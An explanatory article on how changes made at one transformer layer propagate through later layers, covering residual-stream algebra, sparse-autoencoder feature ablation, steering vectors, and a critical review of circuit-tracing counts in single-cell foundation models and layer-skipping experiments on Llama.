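# How far an intervention's effects travel through the layers of a transformer

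## What does it mean for a change at one layer to reach later layers?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence through a stack of similar layers, from a handful in small research models to about a hundred in the largest. Large language models are transformers, and biologists have also trained transformers on gene activity in single cells and on protein sequences. Researchers learn much of what they know about these models' internals by intervening on them. They change some of the numbers at one layer while the model runs, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the result with an unmodified run on the same input.

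A change at one layer may fade, persist, or grow as it passes through later layers, and which of these happens affects what an experiment can show. Suppose a researcher removes something at layer 5 and finds no difference at layer 25. The layers in between may not have used it. They may also have compensated for the loss, or spread its effects so thinly that the measurement missed them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need an exact account of how a change travels and an agreed definition of what counts as reaching a later layer.

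### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector, called the activation, for each token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width.

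Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the incoming vector instead of replacing that vector. The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and all the updates so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this stream as a communication channel between layers. They pointed out that information therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it.

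Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out one layer of the Llama and Qwen models in four steps:

a = Attention(Norm(h))
h′ = h + a
m = MLP(Norm(h′))
next h = h′ + m

Norm rescales a vector to a standard length before the sublayer receives it. (This is the pre-norm design; the older post-norm design normalises the stream itself after each addition.) If F stands for everything the layer adds, a and m together, the four steps shrink to one:

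h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l. It includes all positions because attention mixes information between them. Each layer has its own function F.

### How a change moves from layer to layer

Now run the model twice on the same input. In the untouched run the stream at layer l is h(l). In the other run a researcher adds a vector d(l) to it, and the same update applies:

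h(l+1) + d(l+1) = h(l) + d(l) + F(h(l) + d(l))

Subtracting the untouched run from the changed one leaves the change alone:

d(l+1) = d(l) + [F(h(l) + d(l)) − F(h(l))]

The term d(l) is the change itself, which the addition passes on unaltered. The bracket is the layer's response, the difference between what the layer adds with the change present and what it would have added without it. The formula is exact for changes of any size, and it contains no factor that makes a change fade with distance. If a layer does not respond, the change leaves as it entered. A change becomes shorter in absolute terms only if a layer's response points at least partly against it.

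For small changes the bracket simplifies. The Jacobian J of a layer is its table of sensitivities: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith number in the layer's update rises as the jth number in its input rises. The response to a small d is then close to J times d, and the whole step is close to (I + J)d, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Over three layers the steps multiply:

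d(4) ≈ (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) d(1)

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, multiplies such products out into paths. For three layers the result is

I + (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) + (J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂) + J₃J₂J₁

The lone I is the carried copy, and each single J is one layer's response to that copy. J₂J₁ is layer 2's response to layer 1's response, and J₃J₂J₁ is a chain through all three layers. A network of L layers has 2^L such paths, because a path can go through or around each layer. In Everett's calculations for a 48-block network, the short paths, which go around most blocks, dominated the total. That network had random weights and no attention sublayers, so the result concerns the architecture before training.

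Trained models look different. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of each layer, with the I included, for Llama 3.1 8B and two other models on 1,000 text samples. They then multiplied the Jacobians across layers and measured the product's effective rank, the number of independent directions that carry most of it. For Llama, the effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. How much a change at the bottom of the network affects the last layer therefore depends strongly on the change's direction. A low effective rank means that a few directions outweigh the others by the end, but it doesn't mean that the others have vanished. In OLMo 3 7B, for which training checkpoints exist, the effective rank for the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42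 after it.

Later layers do not necessarily shrink a change. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) computed the Jacobians of the separate parts of a layer and found that attention and the MLP expand small disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connection counteract the expansion.

### Features, ablation and steering

A raw activation of 4,096 numbers is hard to interpret, so researchers describe it, and changes to it, in terms of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, say, that the text is about refrigeration. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give its two equations:

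z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)
x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of coefficients, one per feature. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of the features' decoder directions (the rows of W_dec), each weighted by its feature's coefficient.

Many SAEs use the TopK rule for σ, which keeps the k features the encoder scores highest and sets all other coefficients to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends this rule because it fixes the number of active features directly. The older method penalised large coefficients during training, which pushed them all towards zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. The kth highest score acts as a cutoff.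 A feature just below it has a coefficient of exactly zero, but a slight change in its score can lift it over the cutoff, and its coefficient then jumps to roughly the cutoff value.

To ablate a feature is to set its coefficient to zero. Because the decoder is a plain sum, this amounts to subtracting the coefficient times the decoder direction from the residual stream, once, at the source layer:

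d = −(coefficient) × (decoder direction)

A feature with coefficient 3 and a decoder direction of length 1 thus gives a change of length 3. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes whole sets of features by subtracting the sum of such terms and then lets the forward pass continue. Researchers subtract from the original activation because the rebuilt activation x̂ is imperfect. The Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4 leave 12.5 and 14.8 per cent of the variance unexplained, so feeding x̂ to the later layers would test the effect of the reconstruction error along with that of the ablation.

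Experimenters can also ablate larger units, such as the output of a whole attention sublayer, by replacing them with zeros or with the output from another prompt. The size of the change varies from input to input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) starts from the observation that zeroing a component, or setting it to its average, removes a different amount of signal on each prompt.

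A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to the stream on every input to change what the model does. In the notation above, d at the source layer is the steering vector itself. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such vectors, one layer at a time, to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B at mathematics. They then followed the resulting change through the later layers.

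Zeroing a feature is a finite change, so the Jacobian formula only approximates its effect. Li tested the approximation from layer 3 to layer 4 of Pythia-70M, predicting the new encoder scores from derivatives alone and then reapplying the TopK rule. The median error in layer 4's coefficients was about 12 per cent of the true change, all of it due to the layer's curvature. That is decent for one layer of a small model, but errors can compound over many layers, which is a reason to rerun the model instead when compute allows.

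### Total and direct effects

When the later layers run again after an intervention, the measured result includes their response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this with terms from causal inference. The total effect of a change is the difference it makes when later components can respond to it. The direct effect is the difference it makes when the experimenter resets every later component to its value in the untouched run, so that only the carried copy arrives. In the path expansion above, the direct effect is the I term alone and the total effect is the whole sum. The indirect effect is the part that travels through at least one later layer.

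Csordás and colleagues use both kinds of measurement between pairs of layers. In one experiment, they skip a layer, let all later layers recompute, and measure how much each later layer's update changes. In another, they remove an earlier layer's contribution from a later layer's input without passing the resulting change on to subsequent layers. The second experiment identifies layers that build directly on an earlier layer's output.

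The direct and total effects can differ completely. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is y = x + f, where f is what a later layer adds. If f is always −x, the output is zero for every x, so a change of 1 in x has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0. If f is instead 0 when x has its normal value and supplies the missing amount when it does not, the total effect is again 0, but the output keeps its normal value because a backup has taken over. An experimenter who sees only that an ablation had no total effect cannot tell whether the signal never reached the output or the network replaced it, but can find out by looking at the untouched run.

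### Reach, size and effect on the output

"The change reached layer 20" may mean three things, and studies in this field measure all of them.

Reach is the number of downstream features that respond to an intervention. To count them, a researcher ablates a source feature, reruns the model, encodes the activations from both runs with each later layer's SAE, and compares the coefficients. Since nearly every coefficient changes slightly in some run, the count needs thresholds. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on models of cells, counts a pair of source and downstream features as a significant edge if the standardised effect exceeds 0.5 and has the same sign in more than 70 per cent of 200 cells. Reach measures the total effect, including the copy of the change that the residual stream carries forward. A downstream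 feature whose encoder picks up the source direction will therefore respond even when no layer in between has computed anything from the change.

The absolute size of a change is the length of d, and its relative size is that length divided by the length of the untouched stream at the same layer. Measuring size requires no feature dictionary or threshold. Attenuation means that reach or size falls with distance from the source layer, and persistence means that it does not.

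The effect on the output is the change in the model's final predictions, usually measured in its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. This effect can be large even when reach is zero. Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where no later layer could respond to it, and it closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one.

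The size of a change in a layer's activations is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studied language models that fail at mathematics problems once the question contains typos or similar noise. Restoring the clean activation recovered the right answer at different layers from those where the noise changed activations most. In the models with the clearest results, the more the noise changed a layer's activations, the less restoring them tended to help.

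An accurate description of the features that respond to a change can still mislead about the output. Li's method predicted the next layer's coefficients far better than the standard method did, but it was worse at predicting whether the model would choose a singular or plural verb. Decoding the features that crossed the TopK cutoff back into an activation gave a larger change than the one that occurred in the model.

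### Dilution, erasure and rotation: an example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two numbers per position. It starts at (3, 4), which has length 5, and a researcher adds d = (2, 0) as it enters layer 1. Three layers follow.

Layer 1 adds (3, 4) in both runs. Layers 2 and 3 add nothing in the untouched run. In the changed run, layer 2 adds −½ times the change in the first number. Layer 3 then subtracts the remaining change from the first number and adds the same amount to the second.

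To count reach, suppose every downstream layer has the same three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A feature's coefficient is the dot product of its direction with the residual stream, with no TopK rule applied. A feature responds if its coefficient changes by at least 0.7.

| Where | Untouched stream | Change | Absolute size | Relative size | Features that respond |
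|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering layer 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.40 | (source) |
| After layer 1 | (6, 8) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.20 | 2 (A, C) |
| After layer 2 | (6, 8) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 1 (A) |
| After layer 3 | (6, 8) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 2 (B, C) |

Layer 1 dilutes the change. The change keeps its absolute size while the stream around it doubles, so it makes up a smaller share of the stream. Layer 2 partly erases the change, because its response, (−1, 0), cancels half of it and reduces its absolute size. Layer 3 rotates the change, altering its direction but not its length.

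The measures give different results for this change. Its absolute size fell by half and its relative size by three quarters. Its reach was the same after layer 3 as after layer 1, but lower after layer 2. That dip depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7, feature C would also count after layer 2, where it moves by 0.6, and the reach would be 2 at every layer.

Suppose the output depends only on the second number of the stream. Then the direct effect is zero, because the second number of the carried copy (2, 0) is zero, while the total effect is 1. The path expansion splits the total change into four terms: the carried copy (2, 0), layer 2's response to the carried copy (−1, 0), layer 3's response to the carried copy (−2, 2), and layer 3's response to layer 2's response (1, −1). These sum to (0, 1).

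A change can shrink along its original direction because the network erased it or because the network rotated it, and only the total size of the change distinguishes the two. Someone who tracked only the original direction would have recorded 2, 2, 1 and 0, and might have concluded that the network had completely erased the change.

In real models the three processes overlap, and each is easy to misread. Erasure does not require a reaction to damage, though it can look like one. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose output weights point against their input weights, and suggested that these neurons clear space in the residual stream for later use. A neuron that always writes −½ times the signal it reads along some direction will halve the effect of a steering vector along that direction. It will also halve the effect of an ablation, because removing the signal also removes the neuron's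 opposition to it. Ahmad and colleagues report this kind of standing opposition in four instruction-tuned models judging statements true or false. Of the 68 downstream directions that responded reliably to the main truth signal, 52 pushed against it. The researchers had picked candidates tied to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion is weak evidence about the average component.

Csordás and colleagues use "erasing" more broadly, for a layer whose update points against the stream as a whole. This describes how a layer affects its input in an ordinary run. It does not determine whether the layer shrinks a particular change, because d depends only on the difference between two runs.

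Rotation is hard to measure because one must choose what to compare the change with. Sinii and colleagues added the same vector at every token and measured, at each later layer, the cosine similarity between the change at individual tokens and the average change (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). One layer later, the similarity was still at least 0.8. It then declined, though never below 0.3, and rose again towards the end of the network. Since the changes at all tokens began in the same direction, the decline means that many of them had turned. This measure does not detect a turn that all tokens make together, so it probably understates the rotation.

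A change may still represent the same concept after its direction has rotated. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked the directions of 17 types of concept through 29 model architectures, without intervening. The mean cosine similarity between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where it forms was 0.285. If models normally rotate a concept's direction, a change along the old direction should rotate too, and a probe fixed to the old direction will show a loss when only the direction representing the concept has changed.

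## How many later features respond, and how does the number change with distance?

The most complete counts of how many later features respond to an intervention come from transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Ihor Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, published two such studies in March 2026. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* covers a small sample of features at each of several source layers across two models. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* covers nearly every feature at one source layer of one model.

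The two models, Geneformer and scGPT, process a cell as a sequence of genes, with one token per gene. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by expression (how active each gene is). It has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and a residual stream of 1,152 numbers. scGPT receives the expression values and has 12 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, had already trained a separate SAE for every layer of both models with the TopK rule (k = 32). Each Geneformer dictionary has 4,608 features, and each scGPT dictionary has 2,048.

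### From an ablation to an edge

For Geneformer, Kendiukhov chose the 30 source features with the richest annotations in databases of gene function at each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15. The inputs were 200 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line. Kendiukhov ablated each source feature in each cell, reran the later layers, encoded the original and ablated runs with each layer's SAE, and recorded the change in every downstream feature. Kendiukhov then computed each change's mean and standard deviation across the 200 cells, and the share of cells in which the change had the same sign as the mean.

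The mean divided by the standard deviation is Cohen's d, a common measure of standardised effect size. An edge counts as significant if d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change has the same sign in more than 70 per cent of the cells. A pair cannot meet the second condition if the TopK rule keeps the downstream feature at zero in both runs for 30 per cent of the cells or more, because the change has no sign in those cells.

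About 80 per cent of the Geneformer edges have a negative d. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, which is confusing. A negative d means the downstream feature weakened when the source feature was removed, so the source had been strengthening it in the ordinary run.

### Counts by source layer and measuring layer

The table shows the number of edges per source feature in Geneformer. The row for all 4,065 layer-5 features comes from the exhaustive study. A cell is blank if the layer comes before the source, if Kendiukhov didn't measure that layer, or if the value appears only in a graph. The last column is each source's total divided by the number of layers measured.

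| Source features | Layers 1–5 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (30) | 200–215 | | | | | 58 | 145 |
| Layer 5 (30) | | 191 | | | | 62 | 116 |
| Layer 5 (4,065) | | 171 | 109 | | | 63 | 114 |
| Layer 11 (30) | | | | 223 | | 145 | 172 |
| Layer 15 (30) | | | | | 279 | 336 | 307 |

The number of later features that respond to an intervention eventually falls for three of the four source layers. For interventions at layer 0, it stays at roughly 200 for five layers, with a slight peak of 215 at layer 3, and then declines to 58 at the end of the network. It declines more steadily for interventions at layer 5, and drops by about a third over six layers for those at layer 11. For interventions at layer 15, the number rises.

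Along each row, the measuring layer gets deeper as the distance from the source grows. Features in deeper layers may be more or less responsive to any disturbance, so a row can't be read as a decay curve over distance alone. In the layer-17 column, the measuring layer is fixed, but the source layer changes with the distance. No arrangement of these numbers can separate the effects of distance, source layer and measuring layer, because the distance is the difference between the two layer numbers.

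The table is evidence against a decay that depends on distance alone. One layer after the source, the count is at least 200 from layer 0, 191 from layer 5, 223 from layer 11 and 279 from layer 15. Two layers after the source, it is at most 215 from layer 0 and 336 from layer 15. Something about late layers raises the count. But layer 17, which is two layers after layer 15, does not respond strongly to every source. For layers 0, 5 and 11, it has the lowest count in the table.

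The number of live features at each layer cannot explain these differences. Some SAE features never activate, and a layer with many such dead features would have lower counts. According to Kendiukhov's companion atlas, however, between 4,538 and 4,606 of the 4,608 features are alive at each layer from 1 to 17. The 58 edges from layer 0 to layer 17 therefore amount to about 1.3 per cent of the live features at layer 17, and the 336 edges from layer 15 amount to about 7 per cent.

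The responding features are also not later versions of the source feature. The atlas compares decoder directions across layers and matches only 2.5 per cent of layer-0 features to a feature at layer 1. The share falls to 0.2 per cent by layer 8, and no layer-0 feature has a match beyond layer 11. Yet ablating a layer-0 feature still changes dozens of features at layer 17, and tracking similar directions through the network would have missed all of these effects.

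In Geneformer, features in layer 0 average 2,459 edges to later features, and features in layer 15 average 615. But edges from layer 0 were measured in 17 later layers, and edges from layer 15 in only two. This works out to about 145 edges per later layer for a layer-0 feature and 308 for a layer-15 feature. Kendiukhov's conclusion that layer-0 features are the most broadly connected therefore holds for the totals but not for the averages per layer.

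### scGPT

For scGPT, Kendiukhov used 30 source features at each of layers 0, 4 and 8, and 200 cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human tissues. For source features at layer 0, the number of responding features stays between about 155 and 176 through layer 6, then falls to 114 at layer 11, the last layer. The number changes less with distance than in Geneformer, and the responding features make up a larger share of the dictionary, with the 114 at layer 11 being 5.6 per cent of its 2,048 features.

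Of the three source layers in *Causal Circuit Tracing*, layer 4 has the most edges per downstream layer. The paper reports averages of 198 from layer 4, 154 from layer 0 and 149 from layer 8. Its totals imply 197, 151 and 126, so the layer 8 figure is doubtful, but layer 4 comes first either way. Kendiukhov suggests that features in the middle of the network gather information and then broadcast it. This is a guess about scGPT's design, since the study covers only three source layers with 30 hand-picked features at each, and a few unusual features at layer 4 could produce the same averages.

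The two models also differ in input as well as architecture, since one processed a uniform cell line and the other processed 88 cell types. When Kendiukhov ran the diverse cells through Geneformer, the counts fell to between a third and a fifth of their K562 values. The absolute numbers in this section therefore apply only to the combinations of model, dictionary and cells tested.

### Totals that do not match

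The edge totals in *Causal Circuit Tracing* are inconsistent. The counts for Geneformer's four source layers are 73,769, 41,684, 30,981 and 18,438, which add up to 164,872. The aggregate graph, which the abstract and most of the analysis rely on, has 52,116 edges. Kendiukhov describes this graph as the union of the edges from all source layers. No source feature belongs to two layers, so the union should contain all 164,872 edges.

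scGPT has the same problem, with 102,547 edges by source layer and 31,380 in the graph. The seven scGPT features listed as the most connected have 30,777 edges between them. If the graph were complete, that would leave about 600 edges for the other 83 source features, although those at layer 8 alone have 11,361. The graph must therefore be missing edges. Perhaps it keeps only the strongest ones for each source, but the paper doesn't mention any such filter.

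The counts by source layer look more reliable. They agree with the attenuation curves (279 + 336 = 615, the average given for layer 15), and their largest count for a single feature also appears in the list of hubs. The missing edges matter more for statistics that describe the whole graph, such as the 80 per cent share of negative edges and the mean absolute d of 1.05, because if the graph contains only a selection of strong edges, these statistics describe only those edges.

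The second study repeats the error. The earlier 52,116 edges come from 120 features at four source layers, but Kendiukhov attributes them to 30 features when comparing them with the second study's 1,393,850 edges. Kendiukhov reports a 27-fold expansion and an earlier average of 1,737 edges per feature. The correct earlier average for layer 5 is 1,389 edges per feature, over 12 downstream layers.

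### Tracing nearly every feature at layer 5

The selected features might not be typical, since a feature with a clear biological meaning could have more or less influence than others. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov therefore traced all 4,065 layer-5 features that were active at 0.1% or more of token positions. To keep the computation to 17.7 hours on one computer, the study used only 20 cells and measured effects at layers 6, 11 and 17.

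There were 694,646 edges at layer 6, 443,381 at layer 11 and 255,823 at layer 17. Dividing by the 4,065 source features gives about 171, 109 and 63 edges per feature. The 30 features selected for being well annotated had 191 edges per feature at layer 6 and 62 at layer 17. That is about an eighth more than for all features at the next layer, and almost the same number at the end of the network. From layer 6 to layer 17, the count fell 2.7-fold for all features and 3.1-fold for the selected ones.

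Kendiukhov found the exhaustive average of 343 edges per feature surprisingly low compared with the supposed 1,737, and suggested that 20 cells gave too little statistical power. With the corrected figure, the averages per measured layer are 114 and 116, which leaves little difference to explain. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many more pairs can pass the threshold by chance with 20 cells than with 200.

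The number of edges per feature was also highly skewed. The median feature had 284 edges across the three layers, eight features had none, and the most connected had 2,138. Of all the features, 759 (18.7 per cent) had more than 500 edges and 72 (1.8 per cent) had more than 1,000. The most connected feature, whose genes relate to the suppression of gene expression, affected about 15 per cent of the live features it could have affected, compared with 2.5 per cent for the average feature.

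In the selective study the skew matters more, since each row of the table averages only 30 features. At layer 0 the counts per feature range from 382 to 8,028. The five largest belong to features for the organisation of the Golgi apparatus (the part of a cell that packages proteins), RNA methylation, the response to growth factors, cholesterol synthesis and RNA splicing. These five supply 42 per cent of the layer-0 edges. Without them the average per downstream layer would be 101 instead of 145. At layer 15, one of the 30 features supplies 18 per cent of the edges. The study gives averages and ranges for each source layer but no medians, so readers can't tell whether the typical feature follows the same curve as the average.

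Some downstream features respond to many of the ablations. The five most responsive in Geneformer are all at layer 16, and the top one changed after the ablation of 93 of the 120 source features. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that layer 16 integrates earlier computations. But only layers 16 and 17 come after all 120 sources, whereas a feature at layer 4 could respond to 30 at most. Late-layer features would therefore top this list even if features in every layer were equally likely to respond to any given earlier source.

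Another of Kendiukhov's conclusions seems too strong. Eight of the 20 largest hubs in the exhaustive study (40 per cent) have no biological annotation, which the paper presents as a sharp contrast with the general rate. But 46 per cent of all 4,065 features have none, so hubs are about as likely as other features to have an annotation. A researcher who traces only annotated features will still miss many of the hubs.

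### What Cohen's d leaves out

The count can stay flat over several layers even as the responses shrink, because Cohen's d ignores scale. Suppose an ablation removes a coefficient of 2 in one cell, 3 in another and 4 in a third. A feature in the next layer falls by half of these amounts, so its changes are −1, −1.5 and −2, with a mean of −1.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a d of −3. A feature ten layers later falls by only a two-hundredth of the removed amounts, or −0.01, −0.015 and −0.02. The mean is then −0.015 and the standard deviation 0.005, so d is again −3. Both pairs count as edges, although the second response is a hundred times smaller.

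A large response may fail the test if it varies too much from cell to cell, because d is the mean change divided by the standard deviation. If the changes are −2, +1 and −0.5, the mean is −0.5, the standard deviation is 1.5, and d is about −0.33.

The published procedure accumulates only the differences between the runs, so the denominator of d must be the standard deviation of those differences. The paper calls it a pooled standard deviation, which usually means the spread of the activations themselves in the two conditions. With that denominator, d would shrink along with the change.

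If every response weakened by the same factor, d and the count would stay the same. The fall in the attenuation curves from layer 6 to layer 17, which Kendiukhov attributes to the "progressive dilution" of the change, must therefore mean that responses become less regular across cells, or that downstream features drop below the TopK cutoff in enough cells to fail the test. The flat stretch from layer 0 to layer 5 in Geneformer means that about as many features respond regularly at layer 5 as at layer 1, though the responses could have halved or doubled in size.

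This measure may also partly explain the hubs. In the example, the removed coefficients have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so d is −3 for every feature that falls in proportion to the removed coefficient, however small the proportion. A source feature whose coefficient barely varies between cells can therefore give a great many downstream features a large d, while one whose coefficient varies widely gives them all a small d. Every cell needs Golgi organisation and RNA splicing, so the coefficients of features for these processes may well vary little. Whether this explains the hubs is an open question because neither study reports how much its source coefficients vary, but it would be easy to check.

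The property casts doubt on another result of the exhaustive study. Kendiukhov ablated related features together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, all measured in d. The joint effect was about 0.74 times the sum for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triplets from the same biological pathway. The paper concludes that the features are redundant and that the redundancy increases as more of them are removed.

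But ratios below 1 in units of d can arise without redundancy, so they are not by themselves evidence of it. Suppose each ablation shifts a downstream feature by an average of m with a standard deviation of s, the shifts vary independently across cells, and joint ablations add them up. Two ablations then give a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of √2 × s. The joint d is √2 × m/s and the separate values sum to 2 × m/s, so the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. For three ablations it is 1/√3, or 0.58. Real features from one pathway are unlikely to be equally strong or fully independent, so the closeness to the published ratios may be partly luck.

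### Comparable counts in language models

No published study appears to have ablated SAE features at several depths in a language model and counted the features that respond at every later layer. Several studies have done part of this.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) ablates a feature and measures the effect on SAE features in the next layer only. It also describes a weakness of all single-feature ablations. If either of two related features is enough to activate a downstream feature, removing just one has no measurable effect, so its influence is missed. The cell-model counts could be too low for the same reason. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with likely predecessors in earlier layers, then tests whether switching off the predecessor also switches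 off its match. Because it tests only these chosen pairs, it doesn't count the other features that respond.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts affected output logits rather than later features. After ablating a feature in GPT-2, the researchers took the changes in the logits at that position and later ones, and divided the square of the sum of their absolute values by the sum of their squares. If n logits change equally and the rest don't change, the result is n, so the formula gives an effective number of affected tokens without a threshold. Ablating an SAE feature gave 10 to 14 per cent of the maximum possible number, while ablating a single entry of the residual stream gave about 60 per cent. Like Cohen's d, this number doesn't show how large the changes are.

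The closest comparison is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), in which Cho, Wu and colleagues ablated features at every layer of several Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models. They ablated only features that each respond to one word and its variants. They measured the effect at later layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to score possible tokens. They report total downstream disruption for two Gemma models, in which ablations in the first quarter of the layers caused 4 to 16 times more disruption than ablations in the last quarter.

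This seems to fit the large totals from layer 0 in Geneformer, and it may have the same cause. Both Gemma models have 26 layers, so a source in the first quarter has about 22 later layers on average, and one in the last quarter has about three. If the total is a sum over later layers, as the name suggests, a constant effect per layer would be enough to make the early totals about seven times as large as the late ones. Cho and colleagues also found that, in Gemma 2 2B, late ablations lowered the model's final score for the feature's own word 13 to 30 times more than early ones did. An early feature in that model can therefore disturb many layers and still make little difference to the prediction of its own word.

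## What do measurements without a feature dictionary show?

Researchers can also compare the activations of the changed and unchanged runs directly. Unlike the feature counts, this comparison preserves the size of a response. But the result is only a length, so it can't show which property of the input has changed.

Csordás and colleagues took measurements without a feature dictionary by skipping whole layers. Most of their results come from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on 10 random examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

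### Skipping a layer

The researchers first run a prompt normally and record the residual stream at every layer. They then run it again without layer s, by passing the stream that enters layer s straight on to the next layer. All later layers run as usual on the altered stream. For each later layer l, they compare what the layer adds to the stream in the two runs:

relative change = ‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h̄(l+1) − h̄(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

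Here h is the stream in the ordinary run, h̄ is the stream in the run without layer s, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The ratio is 0 if layer l adds the same vector in both runs, and 1 if the difference between the two updates is as long as the ordinary update, as happens when the layer stops adding anything. The researchers compute this ratio at every token of every prompt and keep the largest value for each pair of layers.

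This ratio differs from the size of a change as defined earlier. Skipping layer s creates a difference d between the two streams, which at first equals minus the layer's update. The numerator of the ratio is the length of F(h + d) − F(h), the change in layer l's update, and it leaves out the copy of d that the stream carries forward. Suppose layer s normally adds a vector of length 4, so skipping it makes the streams differ by 4. If layer l adds the same vector in both runs, the streams still differ by 4 afterwards, but the ratio is 0. If layer l normally adds a vector of length 2 and its update changes by a vector of length 1, the ratio is 0.5, whatever has happened to the original difference. The method therefore identifies later layers that compute something from the missing update, but it doesn't measure whether the change itself fades.

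### Strong responses to early layers, weak responses to late ones

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly changes what later layers add, while skipping one in the second half has little effect on it. But when Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping a layer changed the model's output probabilities, late layers mattered about as much as early ones.

Both results can hold because the residual stream carries a late layer's update to the output, so the update can change the prediction even if no later layer responds to it. The researchers conclude that the second half of the network makes many largely independent adjustments to the prediction. The logit lens gives this some support, since the prediction decoded from the stream starts to approach the final one around the middle of the network, and its five most likely tokens begin to match the final five.

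Differences in update size may explain part of the pattern. In the same model, a layer's update is a much smaller share of the stream in the second half than in the first, except in the last few layers. Skipping a late layer is therefore a weaker intervention, and it should produce weaker responses even if late layers are as sensitive as early ones.

The researchers ran the experiment in three versions, which differ in the routes a change can take.

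| Version | Where layer s's update is missing | Where they measure | Routes to the measured layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Every position | Every position | All |
| Future tokens only | Positions up to a random point | Positions after that point | Only routes that pass through attention |
| Direct effect only | The input of one later layer | That layer's update | The carried copy alone |

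The results above come from the version with all tokens. In the future-token version, the later positions are still unchanged immediately after layer s. Any difference there must have come through attention in a later layer, since only attention moves information between positions. Measured this way, the second half of the network has almost no effect on later layers, apart from a few layers at the very top. Its effect on the predictions for later tokens is also small. The exceptions are in the region where updates become larger again relative to the stream, which may fully explain them.

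Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the residual stream at one token position and one layer with an average over many examples, then measured how much the predicted answer changed. For an arithmetic problem, the replacement affected the prediction at every token until about the middle of the network and had very little effect afterwards, apparently because later positions had already taken in the information they needed. The results were less clear for a question that required two linked facts, but replacements in the second half of the layers again had little effect.

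To measure the direct effect, the researchers subtract layer s's update from the input of one later layer and recompute only that layer. (The published formula subtracts h(s), the whole stream entering layer s, but the description fits only if the subtracted vector is the update, h(s+1) − h(s).) At future tokens, the effect stands out for a few scattered pairs of layers, and the layers in a pair can be far apart. The researchers interpret these pairs as possible circuits, like the induction heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. How strongly one layer responds directly to another therefore depends on what the two layers do, and the distance between them doesn't predict it well.

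Ten word problems are a small sample, but the division into halves also appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, in the instruction-tuned 70B model and, less sharply, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The researchers also repeated the future-token measurement on harder problems, with 20 examples at each difficulty level of a mathematics benchmark and 20 for each number of steps in a set of multi-step questions. The average layer number, weighted by how much each layer affected later ones, did not rise with difficulty.

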